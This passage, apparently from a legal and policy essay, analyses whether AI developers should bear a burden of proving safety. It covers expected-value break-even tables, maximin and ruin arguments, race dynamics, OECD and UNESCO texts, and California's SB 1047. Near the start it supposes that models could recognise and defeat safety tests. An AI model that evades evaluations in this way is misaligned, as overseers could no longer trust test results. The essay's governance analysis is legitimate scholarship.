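The following figures are illustrative, not estimates. If the delay costs $1 trillion, testing averts half of catastrophes, and a catastrophe costs $1,000 trillion (eight or nine years of the world's output), the delay is worth its cost when the chance of catastrophe exceeds 0.2%. With the cost of delay fixed at $1 trillion, the break-even probability changes as follows.

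| Loss from a catastrophe | Testing averts 50% | Testing averts 10% | Testing averts 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 trillion | 2% | 10% | Never pays |
| $1,000 trillion | 0.2% | 1% | 10% |
| $10,000 trillion | 0.02% | 0.1% | 1% |

The quality of the tests matters as much as the size of the catastrophe. If models can recognise and defeat most tests, d may be close to 1%, and even someone who accepts the 5% estimate of risk would reject the delay in the middle row. A government could make the same delay worthwhile by improving the tests.

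The survey figures cannot be used directly as p in this formula, because they cover the risk from all AI over decades and p is the risk from the model under review. If a 3% risk were spread evenly over 75 yearly generations of models, each generation would carry a risk of about 0.04%, too little to justify a $1 trillion delay in the main example. But if most of the risk came from the first few systems to outperform people, their risk would be far more than enough to justify that delay.

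This favours a rule that becomes stricter with capability over one that delays every model equally. Bengio and colleagues propose such a rule in their 2024 paper. Its requirements would take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. The rule would spare small, predictable models and low-risk academic research.

A well-known weakness of expected value is that, when possible losses are enormous, it can let whoever imagines the largest disaster determine policy. If L includes everyone who might live in the future, it could easily be a million times larger than in the example. The break-even probability would then fall to two in a billion, and anyone who could describe a scenario slightly more likely than that could stop a model.

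Many philosophers respond by requiring that a risk meet a minimum level of plausibility. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that writers on precaution call this an "anti-paranoia requirement" or a "de minimis requirement", the latter after the legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. But a fixed cutoff gives people a reason to divide a risk into pieces that each fall below it. If regulators ignored any risk below 0.1%, a hundred models with a 0.05% risk each would all pass, although together they would carry a risk of almost 5%. To prevent this, regulators would have to apply the cutoff to a whole development programme as well as to each model.

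### Deciding without reliable probabilities

Someone who distrusts every estimate of p may want a decision rule that does not need one. The simplest is maximin, which selects the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. If releasing AGI could end in extinction, and the worst result of holding it back is slower growth and fewer cures, maximin favours holding it back.

It would give the same answer even if the chance of extinction were one in a trillion and the benefits were certain. It also gives no answer if both options could end in extinction. For example, without AGI, a pandemic that AGI might have stopped could kill everyone.

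Stephen Gardiner tried to confine maximin to the cases where it makes sense. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), he adapted conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls. Decision-makers should use maximin only if

- they have no reliable information about probabilities;
- they care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options could have unacceptable outcomes;
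- the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

AGI probably meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes, and a tenfold disagreement among forecasters partly meets the condition about probabilities. The disagreement about which outcomes are realistic is the same as the dispute about existential risk. The condition that people care little about the gains is the hardest to meet. A healthy person in a rich country might care little about becoming ten times richer, but someone with an incurable disease may care a great deal about a cure that only AGI would find in time.

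*There is no core to precaution* uses practices from navigation to argue that no single decision rule captures precaution. A ship's crew can keep a lookout, slow down in fog and leave a wide margin around rocks without ranking these practices from weak to strong. For AI, this view would favour a collection of safeguards over a single rule, although a statute would still have to say which safeguards suffice.

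Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, propose a more absolute rule for a narrower class of danger. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for harm that stays local, but not for "ruin", which spreads through a whole system and allows no recovery. For actions that might cause global ruin, they want scientific near-certainty of safety and put the burden of proof on the proponent.

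Taleb and colleagues argue partly that small risks of ruin accumulate with repetition. If an action carries a one in ten thousand chance of ruin, taking it once seems reasonable, but taking it 100 times carries about a 1% chance, and taking it 46,000 times about a 99% chance. They conclude that society must treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. They add that extinction destroys all future value, so its harm is infinite and no finite benefit can outweigh even a small chance of it.

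This argument applies to AI only if the harm could spread worldwide. That is plausible for autonomous systems that can copy themselves or break into networks, but not for a program that sorts invoices. The argument from repetition also holds only if the risk from each new model does not shrink quickly. If each model were half as dangerous as the last, starting at one in ten thousand, the total risk would never reach two in ten thousand, however many models followed. Whether frontier models are becoming safer or more dangerous therefore matters more than the number of releases.

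Treating extinction as an infinite loss creates a further problem. If delaying AI also carried some chance of extinction, both options would have an infinite expected loss, so expected loss could not be used to choose between them. Taleb and colleagues could reply that the natural risk of extinction is practically zero, since life on Earth has survived for billions of years. This reply is stronger for asteroids than for nuclear war or engineered pandemics, because life has no comparable record of surviving those.

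Sunstein makes a broader version of this objection. He argues that strong precaution defeats itself, because every option carries some risk and a principle that forbids risky steps therefore forbids them all. He thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people attend to some dangers and neglect others. They weigh losses more heavily than missed gains, assume that nature is benign and focus on hazards that come easily to mind. They also tend to react to a terrible outcome without asking how likely it is. An AI rule written by people whose fears came from films about killer robots might well have these faults.

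His objection defeats a rule against taking any risk, but it is less damaging to a rule that covers only catastrophic harms, provided its drafters also weigh the risks of delay. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) himself accepts precautions against worst-case scenarios when a catastrophe is possible. He gives three grounds: people sometimes underestimate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians delay when the costs are immediate and the benefits are distant, and some dangers have no known probabilities. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he adds that regulators should pay for an "option" to prevent a harm later when it is irreversible and they know little about it.

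A company that tests a model internally before releasing it can still choose whether to release it, but it cannot undo publishing the model's weights. Sunstein's catastrophic version of the precautionary principle therefore requires a credible catastrophe and a precaution that gains time or information. It does not determine how much to give up to keep that choice open, and it can support either delay or release when delay would also cause irreversible losses.

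### The people who would have benefited

Deaths that earlier medical progress would have prevented are irreversible too. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI would prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths worldwide each year. A one-year delay would then mean 6 million more deaths. If a government values each life at $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use, the cost of the delay in the main example rises from $1 trillion to $61 trillion, and the break-even probability rises from 0.2% to about 12%.

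But the government would then have to value the victims of a catastrophe the same way. At $10 million each, the deaths of 8 billion people would cost $80,000 trillion, and the break-even probability would fall back to about 0.15%. Lost cures are a serious objection to long delays and weak tests, but they do not justify ignoring a 1% chance of extinction if testing would halve it. A delay may also do less harm than this example suggests, because researchers can keep using existing models while a more powerful one is delayed.

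Two economic models formalize the tradeoff between growth and danger. The first, in Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), describes a technology that could raise productivity in many sectors but might also cause a disaster. Society learns about the danger over time. The best policy in this model is usually to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later, as people become more confident it is safe.

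In their model, if the damage would be large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because a more productive technology would also do more damage. Firms in the model adopt too quickly when they do not pay for all the harm they cause.

Charles Jones considers extinction directly in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest example, AI raises living standards by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, and society can stop using it at any time. Let g be the growth rate, δ the yearly risk, and v the value of a year of life divided by what a person consumes in that year. It pays to continue as long as

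v < g / δ

Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones starts v at 6. With growth of 10% and a risk of 1%, society should stop when v reaches 10. As people grow richer, v rises, because they have more to lose by dying and gain less from each further purchase. How fast it rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption declines.

If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, and society should continue for 40 years. Survivors would be about 55 times richer, but the chance of extinction would be about one third. If γ is 2, each doubling adds less than the one before, and society should stop after about four and a half years. People would then be 57% richer, and the cumulative risk of extinction would be about 4%.

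So a modest disagreement about the value of wealth can change the acceptable risk from 4% to 33%. A high γ also nearly meets Gardiner's condition that people care relatively little about further gains. But Jones finds that people would accept much more risk if AI also lengthened their lives. Someone who cares only about people now alive might gamble on a technology that doubled their remaining years, but someone who also values future generations would accept much less risk.

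The models differ partly because they make different assumptions about what follows a disaster. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society survives, so the main reason for caution is that waiting brings information. In Jones's model, the disaster is extinction, so the decision depends on how much people value the gains relative to their lives. Acemoglu and Lensman's result more directly supports placing a burden of proof on developers, provided that people can learn about the technology's dangers without using it widely. If they learn mainly by using it, a long delay would postpone the evidence as well as the danger.

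### A less careful rival

Delay in one country could also let another country build AGI first. If the rival takes fewer precautions, a careful country might increase the total risk by slowing down. The break-even condition can include this effect. Let r be the additional chance of a catastrophe that results from the rival's gain. Delay then pays when

p × d × L − r × L > C

Suppose again that delaying for testing costs $1 trillion and a catastrophe would cause a loss of $1,000 trillion. Suppose also that the careful country's model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and that testing would halve it, removing 0.5 percentage points of risk. If the delay makes the rival 10 percentage points more likely to finish first, and the rival's system would be 3 percentage points more likely to cause a catastrophe, the delay also adds 0.3 points of risk. The net reduction is 0.2 points, worth $2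 trillion, which is more than the delay costs. If the delay made the rival 20 points more likely to finish first, it would add 0.6 points and increase the overall risk, even before counting any other cost.

The objection is therefore strong when the race is close and the rival is more reckless. It is weaker if the careful country's lead is longer than the delay, or if the rival depends on copying or stealing the leader's models. The objection also holds only if the winner can control the AGI it builds, because winning the race otherwise brings no security.

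*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team can improve its chance of winning by skimping on precautions. In this model, having more teams, greater hostility between them, or more knowledge of one another's progress can increase the danger. A government that demands evidence from developers might therefore have a reason to keep some of it confidential.

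An agreement between the leading countries would answer the objection best, because each could then delay without falling behind. Bengio and colleagues (2024) want national institutions to have the power to pursue such agreements. Without one, a leading country could still require tests short enough to finish before its rivals caught up, but it would struggle to justify a delay of several years.

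### A burden of proof or a prohibition

People who accept the existential-risk argument still disagree about what to do about it. Bengio and colleagues conclude that governments cannot treat powerful frontier systems as "safe unless proven unsafe", because tests can easily miss dangers. They want developers to show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits. They also want governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, or halt it until adequate protections exist.

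The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, published a more restrictive demand in October 2025. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing AI that would significantly outperform all people at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, whose names are also on the 2024 paper, signed it.

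| | Bengio and colleagues | *Statement on Superintelligence* |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Frontier AI, with stricter measures for the most capable systems | Superintelligence |
| Who supplies the evidence | The developer | Open |
| What the evidence must show | Risks within acceptable limits | Safe and controllable development, by broad scientific consensus |
| Whose acceptance is necessary | Government, with help from experts and auditors | Scientists and the public |
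| Default | Development may continue under rules, subject to a halt | No development |

The two demands are compatible, since a government could prohibit superintelligence and place a burden of proof on developers of less capable systems, but they require different arguments. Bengio and colleagues think their approach can work even among people who disagree about how powerful AI will become, because developers can more easily show that a system with limited capabilities is safe. Someone who expects slow progress would therefore expect the rule to burden developers little. To support a prohibition, people must accept in advance that superintelligence is dangerous enough to forgo its benefits indefinitely.

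The statement also leaves open how scientists would reach a consensus without a superintelligence to study. They would have to rely on theory and on experiments with weaker systems, which might behave differently. That uncertainty may be a good reason to keep the prohibition, but if no evidence could ever be enough to lift it, its supporters would need to defend a permanent ban.

Under the burden of proof that Bengio and colleagues propose, a developer could proceed once the government accepted its evidence, even if most people opposed the project. The statement also requires public consent, so a developer with excellent evidence would still have to wait until the public agreed.

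## Why the OECD and UNESCO texts on AI do not require precaution

A legislator would find it easier to place a burden of proof on AI developers if governments had already accepted the idea internationally. Two sets of AI principles have wide government support. OECD members, most of them wealthy democracies, adopted one in May 2019, and G20 leaders welcomed principles drawn from it the next month. Members of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted the other in November 2021.

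Neither text requires a developer to prove that a system is safe. The OECD text does not mention precaution, but the UNESCO text does in passages about the environment, one of which comes close to imposing a burden of proof.

### What the OECD asks for instead

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) states that AI systems should not pose "unreasonable" safety or security risks in normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions. This is a rough safety standard, but the Recommendation does not specify who has to show that a system meets it or who loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

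The OECD relies mainly on risk management. It asks everyone with an active role in an AI system to apply "a systematic risk management approach" to every phase from design to retirement. A company could do this carefully, conclude that it cannot tell whether a model is dangerous, and still release it, which a strong precautionary rule would forbid.

When the OECD's members revised the text in May 2024, they added an override clause. If a system risks causing "undue harm" or behaves in undesired ways, people should be able to override it, repair it or safely take it out of service. Developers would have to prepare for this beforehand, but the clause is still a way to correct mistakes once a system is running. It works only if someone notices the mistake in time, which OpenAI did not do during the attack on Hugging Face.

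The accountability clauses come closer to a burden of proof. Under them, developers and users should keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable so that they can respond to inquiries, which resembles a burden of production. A regulator could use the records to investigate a model but would still have to make the case against it.

The OECD also qualifies these duties as "consistent with the state of the art". This matters for frontier models because no existing test can rule out every dangerous ability. Under the OECD's wording, the lack of such a test limits what anyone can expect of a developer. It would count against release if the developer carried the burden of persuasion.

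The hypothetical model discussed earlier succeeded in one of twenty attempted cyberattacks, a result that left it unclear whether the model was too dangerous to release. A developer following the OECD text would assess the risk, keep records of the test and make sure it could shut the model down. The developer could then release the model without running the larger test that might settle the question.

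Much of the OECD text's guidance for governments is about bringing AI into use. It recommends that they support the transition from research to deployment, consider controlled environments for testing, and adapt their rules to encourage innovation and competition. In the preamble, the OECD's members acknowledge that the implications of future AI "may be hard to foresee". They then observe that trustworthy systems will spread more easily, whereas a precautionary text would say what governments should do about that uncertainty.

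More recent OECD work focuses more on the future. *Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) recommends "anticipatory governance", in which officials monitor AI incidents for early signs of new threats, explore long-term scenarios and use regulatory sandboxes, where firms can test products under supervision. These methods could help officials learn sooner that a danger is plausible, but they do not determine whether officials should allow a system while the danger remains unproven, as a precautionary rule must.

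### Where UNESCO names precaution

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (2021) first mentions precaution in paragraph 18, which says that people involved with AI systems must comply with laws, standards and practices, "such as precaution", that protect the environment. The rest of the paragraph is about carbon footprints and natural resources. It might require a company to take precautions if its data centre could drain a river, but not if its model could help someone break into a bank.

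The UNESCO Recommendation's general protections against harm are in paragraphs 25 and 26. Paragraph 25 calls for risk assessment wherever any harm to people, their rights, society or the environment might occur, and for measures to "preclude the occurrence of such harm". This threshold is lower than the Rio Declaration's, since the harm need not be serious or irreversible. But the paragraph does not address scientific uncertainty or require anyone to prove that the measures work.

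Under paragraph 26, the choice to use AI needs to be justified. The method should be proportionate to a legitimate aim, respect human rights, suit the context and rest on "rigorous scientific foundations". A government could develop this requirement into a burden of proof. But a system could meet all these criteria as written while its developer knew little about its most dangerous abilities.

Paragraph 26 also calls for "final human determination" when a decision may be irreversible, hard to reverse or a matter of life and death. Under this clause a doctor, for instance, should decide whether to end a treatment, not a diagnostic program. The clause would change little about how a frontier model is released, because a human executive already makes that decision.

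Paragraph 51 of the UNESCO text provides more support for requiring evidence beforehand. Systems identified as potential risks to human rights should be tested broadly before they reach the market, in real-world conditions if necessary. But the text sets no result that a system must achieve, so a developer could run the tests, obtain an unclear result and still comply.

The UNESCO Recommendation's strongest precautionary wording is in paragraph 86, in the chapter on the environment. It asks governments to ensure that developers and users favour AI methods that need less data and energy. It also calls for requirements to ensure there is evidence either that an AI application "will have the intended effect" or that its safeguards can support the justification for using it. If neither can be shown, "the precautionary principle must be favoured". Where the environmental damage would be disproportionate,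 "AI should not be used".

It is unclear which AI applications the demand for evidence covers. The chapter heading and the opening sentence suggest that the whole paragraph is about environmental damage. But whether an application has its intended effect is not an environmental matter, and only the final clause is limited to the environment. A lawyer could therefore argue that the demand covers every AI application, though the narrower reading fits the context better.

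Even on the broader reading, developers would not have to prove safety. Because of the word "or", they could meet the requirement by showing only that an application works. A model that reliably finds software flaws would meet it, even though the model works for criminals as well as defenders. The paragraph does attach a consequence to missing evidence, as a burden of persuasion would, but it does not define the precautionary principle. A government that "favoured" the principle could therefore choose anything from a warning label to a ban.

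UNESCO's Recommendation includes precaution, but it does not support requiring AI developers to prove safety. No one could enforce it against a developer or a state, because UNESCO's members apply it "on a voluntary basis". OECD recommendations are also not legally binding, although governments that adhere to them make a political commitment.

### How precaution entered UNESCO's text

UNESCO already had a broader definition of precaution, which could apply to a dangerous AI model without any change of wording. In *The Precautionary Principle* (2005), its ethics commission, COMEST, proposed that people should act to avoid or reduce "morally unacceptable harm that is scientifically plausible but uncertain". Such harm could be a threat to human life or health, or harm imposed without adequate regard for the human rights of those affected. COMEST wanted any measures to be proportionate and people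 to weigh the consequences of both action and inaction.

COMEST also wrote the 2019 study on which UNESCO based its decision to prepare an AI text. UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), a briefing for the experts who would draft that text, listed the study and a COMEST report on robots as suggested sources but omitted the 2005 report on precaution. The list was only indicative, so the experts could still have consulted the 2005 report.

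In its table of possible principles, the same briefing gives the wrong text for the "prudence principle" of the Montreal Declaration, a set of AI principles that the University of Montreal published in 2018. UNESCO printed the declaration's separate principle on human responsibility under that heading. Under the actual prudence principle, developers should anticipate harmful consequences and take measures to avoid them. An expert who relied on the table would have missed one of the candidate principles closest to precaution.

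The briefing did raise some demanding ideas. It suggested that a government should ask whether AI is appropriate at all in a given public service before asking which kind to use, and it mentioned ethics officers who could veto projects.

The experts then wrote UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation*, dated 15 May 2020, which does not mention precaution. They revised it after a public consultation that summer, and government representatives negotiated the final wording in 2021.

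| Subject | First draft, May 2020 | Adopted text, November 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection | Follow the relevant laws | Comply with laws, standards and practices "such as precaution" |
| Missing evidence | No rule | Favour the precautionary principle, in the environment chapter |
| Possible harm | Avoid unintended harms | Assess the risk and take measures to preclude any harm |
| Irreversible decisions | No separate rule | Final decision by a human |
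| Testing before release | No requirement | Broad testing of systems that may threaten human rights |
| Certification | Similar to that for medical devices | A form of "soft governance" |
| Research on safety | Continuous support, to avoid "catastrophic harms" | Continuous support, with no mention of catastrophe |

The adopted text contains more about precaution, prevention and testing than the first draft, but it drops two ideas that would have helped the case for a burden of proof on frontier models. The first was certification like that for medical devices, which could have required makers to supply evidence of safety before sale. The second was a mention of catastrophic harms. It came in a sentence about research on "long-term AI", so at least some of the experts had such dangers in mind in 2020.

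### Testing the explanations

Neither text comes with an official explanation of why it lacks a general duty of precaution. Several explanations are plausible, and the documents support some better than others.

The drafting histories give little support to the idea that the need for consensus kept a precaution requirement out of the texts. Under the OECD's founding convention, members make recommendations by mutual agreement, so a single determined government could have blocked a clause it disliked. But this would explain the absence of a requirement only if someone had proposed one, and the OECD's own account of the drafting, which covers four meetings of an expert group with more than 50 members and then approval in committee, mentions no such proposal. At UNESCO, precaution was missing from the experts' first draft and was added later, which is the opposite of what one would expect if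 negotiation had weakened the text.

The voluntary form of the texts explains even less, because governments usually find it easier to accept strong words in a document that nobody can enforce. The Rio Declaration is not a binding treaty either, and governments still accepted precaution in it. Voluntary form explains why paragraph 86 of UNESCO's text creates no legal duty, but not why the text confines precaution to the environment.

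Concern for innovation is a better-supported explanation, because it appears in both texts. The OECD wants a policy environment that "preserves economic incentives to innovate". UNESCO says that addressing risks "should not hamper innovation and development" and that certification should not burden small firms excessively. But UNESCO's members also accepted paragraph 86, so they evidently did not think this concern ruled out precaution altogether.

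The OECD and UNESCO texts also concentrate on harms that people were already suffering. The OECD's 2019 list of risks consisted of privacy, digital security, safety and bias. The 2024 revision added human rights, labour rights and intellectual property, but not extinction, which many prominent researchers had publicly warned about by then. UNESCO's text discusses discrimination, surveillance and unequal access at length. Governments can document and often correct these harms, so they may have seen less need for a rule about unproven dangers.

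American opposition is the most specific explanation. In November 2020, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-21-06, guidance on AI regulation that told federal agencies to avoid "a precautionary approach that holds AI systems to an impossibly high standard" and so denies society their benefits. The administration clearly opposed strong precaution. But the memorandum came eighteen months after the OECD adopted its principles, and it was addressed to American agencies, not to negotiators in Paris.

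An executive order of February 2019, which called for the memorandum, is some earlier evidence of the same attitude. In it, the president asked officials to consider ways to reduce barriers to the use of AI. The United States was a full member of the OECD, so the text needed its agreement that May. It probably would have resisted a precautionary clause, but these documents don't show that it needed to.

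American pressure is an even weaker explanation for the UNESCO text. The United States had left the organisation at the end of 2018 and attended the talks on the Recommendation only as a non-member observer, so it could state its views but not vote. If American pressure kept a general duty of precaution out of the text, it must have worked through other governments, and showing that requires evidence from the negotiations.

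The written record suggests that the drafters wanted AI to spread, worried mostly about harms they could already see, and thought of precaution, if they thought of it at all, as a principle for the environment.

### Texts on AI that invoke precaution

Other drafters have since applied the principle to AI itself, most clearly in the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. In the introduction to its safety and security chapter, signatories recognise the important role of the precautionary principle, particularly for systemic risks (large-scale dangers from the most capable models) where scientific data do not yet permit a complete assessment.

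The European Commission set much the same trigger for precaution in 2000. Under the Code, developers identifying risks should also consider where adoption and research are heading, not only what models do today. A developer might have to examine a danger that its current model barely shows because the trend suggests it will soon be real.

That makes the list of risks longer, but it does not settle who bears the burden of proof when the evidence about one of them is inconclusive. Any duty to hold a model back has to come from the Code's separate commitments on whether risks are acceptable. Not every developer accepts the Code, either. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign it.

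Brazil's Bill 2338, introduced in the Senate in May 2023, goes further on what counts as evidence. It lists precaution among the principles for developing and using AI, and applies it to impact assessments. When a system might have effects that are irreversible or hard to reverse, assessors must also consider incipient, incomplete or speculative evidence. In Alan Randall's general form of the principle, this lowers E, the level of evidence that calls for a response.

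A rule like this is attractive for AGI because most evidence of the gravest dangers is incomplete or speculative, but it is also risky because speculation is easy to produce. The bill would require assessors to consider such evidence but does not make it decisive, which is a reasonable compromise if the assessors are competent. The Senate passed an amended version of the bill in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house.

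Unlike the OECD and UNESCO texts, the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is a treaty, so it binds the states that ratify it once it is in force for them. It comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Its article on risk management does not name precaution, but some of its duties would serve a precautionary purpose. States must adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Where appropriate, these measures must include testing before a system's first use. States must also assess the need for a moratorium or ban on uses they consider incompatible with those values.

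A government could do more to prevent harm under this treaty than under a text that contains only praise for precaution. But the phrase "where appropriate" gives each state much discretion, and the treaty requires states to assess whether a ban is needed but not to impose one. As under UNESCO's paragraph 51, a developer might have to test a system without having to show that it passed.

### Whether states already have a precautionary duty

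The wording of the AI texts would matter less if general international law already obliged states to take precautions against AI. The legal scholars Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that it does. They hold that expert alarm about AGI meets the Rio threshold, and their argument depends on two further legal steps.

One argument for requiring precaution is that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, so it applies beyond the treaties that mention it. The argument then connects the principle with the right to life. Human rights law already requires states to protect people from threats to their lives, including those from private companies. If states must interpret that duty in light of the precautionary principle, they cannot wait for scientific certainty before regulating a technology that might kill everyone.

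This argument is appealing because it needs no new treaty. The right to life protects people, so the argument also avoids the objection that precaution applies only to the environment. It would be odd if states had to take precautions against an uncertain threat to a fishery but not to everyone alive.

The claim that precaution is a general principle of law is the weakest step in the argument. When the United States and Canada challenged the EU's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, the EU relied partly on the precautionary principle. In 1998, the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization declined to decide the principle's status. It observed that some regard precaution as part of customary environmental law, but that its wider acceptance was less than clear. It also held that the principle could not override the EU's treaty obligation to base such measures on a risk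 assessment.

In 2006, a World Trade Organization panel again declined to answer the question, in a dispute over genetically modified crops. Neither case was about software, and leaving the question open did not mean rejecting the principle. But the argument Druzin and his co-authors make depends on states having already accepted the principle, and these rulings show that its acceptance was still in dispute.

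The trade agreement at issue in both cases contains a limited form of precaution. When scientific evidence is insufficient, a country may adopt a provisional measure based on the information it has, but it must then seek the missing information and review the measure within a reasonable time. An AI law could similarly allow a temporary hold on a model, provided that it also required someone to run the tests that might end the hold.

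Courts have since become more receptive to precaution in environmental cases. In 2011, the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards making the precautionary approach part of customary law. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice treated precaution as part of the care that states must take to protect the climate. These opinions help Druzin and his co-authors show that the principle has legal force, but they concern the environment and do not show that the principle extends to AI.

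Some scholars doubt that the precautionary principle is definite enough to create a duty anywhere. The international lawyer Daniel Bodansky objected in 1991 that it is too vague to be a regulatory standard, because it does not specify how much caution to take. The objection is more serious outside environmental law, where fewer treaties specify what the principle requires. A state accused of breaking a precautionary duty on AI could fairly ask whether it should have banned training, required tests or only funded research.

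The precautionary principle has never been purely environmental. The European Commission's guidance of 2000 covers human, animal and plant health, and COMEST's definition covers threats to human life from any activity. Supporters of extending the principle to AI can also point to the EU's Code of Practice. But the OECD and UNESCO texts give them little support. Both set out what governments expected of AI, but the OECD text omits precaution and the UNESCO text places it in passages about the environment. Omissions from voluntary texts are weak evidence about law, but these give little sign that states believed they already had a general duty of precaution.

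Even if Druzin and his co-authors are right, the duty they describe falls on states and does not imply that developers must prove safety. In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), Argentina argued before the International Court of Justice that precaution obliged Uruguay to prove that a pulp mill on their shared river would not cause significant damage. The court accepted that a precautionary approach might be relevant to interpreting the treaty between the two countries, but not that it reversed the burden of proof. It did expect Uruguay to cooperate by providing evidence in its possession. On that reasoning, a country that sued another over an AI project it considered dangerous could ask for the developer's test results, but would still have to prove the danger.

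## Setting the standard of proof

A legislature can impose the burden of proof that the court declined to read into the precautionary principle. It then has to decide how strong the developer's evidence must be, by setting how much risk a model may carry and how confident anyone must be that the risk is no higher. For example, it could require "less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure, with 95% confidence." If it requires only that models be "safe", whoever reads the evidence has to decide both.

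### Five standards

Drafters can choose among five common standards, or combine them.

| Standard | What the developer must show | What a court or regulator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Zero risk | The model cannot cause the harm | Whether anyone can find a single counterexample |
| Numerical limit | The estimated risk is below a stated number | The data, the calculation and its assumptions |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Any further safeguard would cost grossly more than it is worth | Whether the developer rejected a safeguard it could afford |
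| No unreasonable risk | The remaining risk is acceptable, given the benefits and alternatives | The size of the remaining risk, though "unreasonable" is a matter of judgement |
| Reasonable care | It did what a careful developer would do | Its records, official guidance and rivals' practice |

Congress set a zero-risk standard in 1958, when it banned food additives that cause cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. Chemists then learned to detect ever smaller traces, so the ban came to cover pesticide residues that posed almost no danger. In 1996 Congress exempted pesticides from the ban and required a "reasonable certainty" of no harm instead. A general-purpose model would breach a zero-risk standard if it gave a single harmful answer.

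Aviation regulators require any failure that would bring down an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which they generally interpret as a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers can support such a figure because they know how often most parts fail and how the parts interact, but nobody has comparable data on language models.

"As low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, comes from British safety law. In a 1949 case about a fatal collapse in a coal mine, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. In a British prosecution, the employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more, so ALARP already operates with a reversed burden of proof.

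In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, the legal scholar Fabian Teichmann (2026) finds the same logic in the EU's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that grades exams. Those rules require providers to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. The AI Act does not guarantee zero risk or set numerical limits for harms such as bias. Teichmann's comparison is helpful but imperfect, because the Act requires providers to reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", which contains no cost test.

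ALARP is stricter than reasonable care. Suppose a safeguard costs $30 million and would prevent $10 million of harm on average. On the usual economic reading of reasonable care, a developer can omit it. ALARP requires the safeguard if the regulator treats a cost as grossly disproportionate only when it exceeds ten times the benefit. But ALARP alone would permit a terrible risk that nobody knows how to reduce, so British regulators also treat some risks as intolerable regardless of cost.

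Reasonable care has a similar gap because it concerns the developer's conduct. A developer might meet that standard and still release a dangerous model if nobody yet knew how to detect the danger. The same release would breach a "no unreasonable risk" standard, which concerns the model itself.

### California's positive safety determination

California's legislature passed a bill that required reasonable care and banned unreasonable risk, a less strict standard than the bill originally set. State senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024 to prevent "critical harms", such as a biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and models of similar ability.

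The first version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) required a developer to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. It also had to allow for a safety margin and later modifications.

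This test was demanding. The hypothetical model's developer could hardly have met it, because one success in twenty attempted cyberattacks left open whether the model was over the 10% danger line.

A developer that failed the test could still train the model if it protected the model against theft, could shut it down promptly, and followed a written safety protocol. After training, the developer could test the model and try again for a determination, or release it with safeguards. The developer had to "refrain" from training or release only if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

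The determination was easy to make for weaker models. A developer could make it if its model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than either a model that already had a determination or a smaller model that "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities.

The developer made the determination itself and certified its reasons under penalty of perjury to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. The determination did not protect a developer that had ignored a reasonably foreseeable risk, such as one already identified by another developer of a comparable model. Under the March version, a developer that made an honest mistake stayed in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024).

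### What the amendments did to the burden

Legislators rewrote the test several times between February and August.

| Version, 2024 | What the developer had to establish | Limit on release |
|---|---|---|
| February | It can "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability, or else it adopts safeguards | "Refrain" if an unreasonable risk remains |
| Early June | "Reasonable assurance" of no hazardous capability earns an optional exemption; otherwise, safeguards | "Refrain" if an unreasonable risk remains |
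| Late June | "Reasonable assurance" that its protocol prevents unreasonable risk, with no exemption | Prohibition if there is an unreasonable risk; auditor's certificate from 2028 |
| August, final | "Reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk | Prohibition if there is an unreasonable risk; no certificate |

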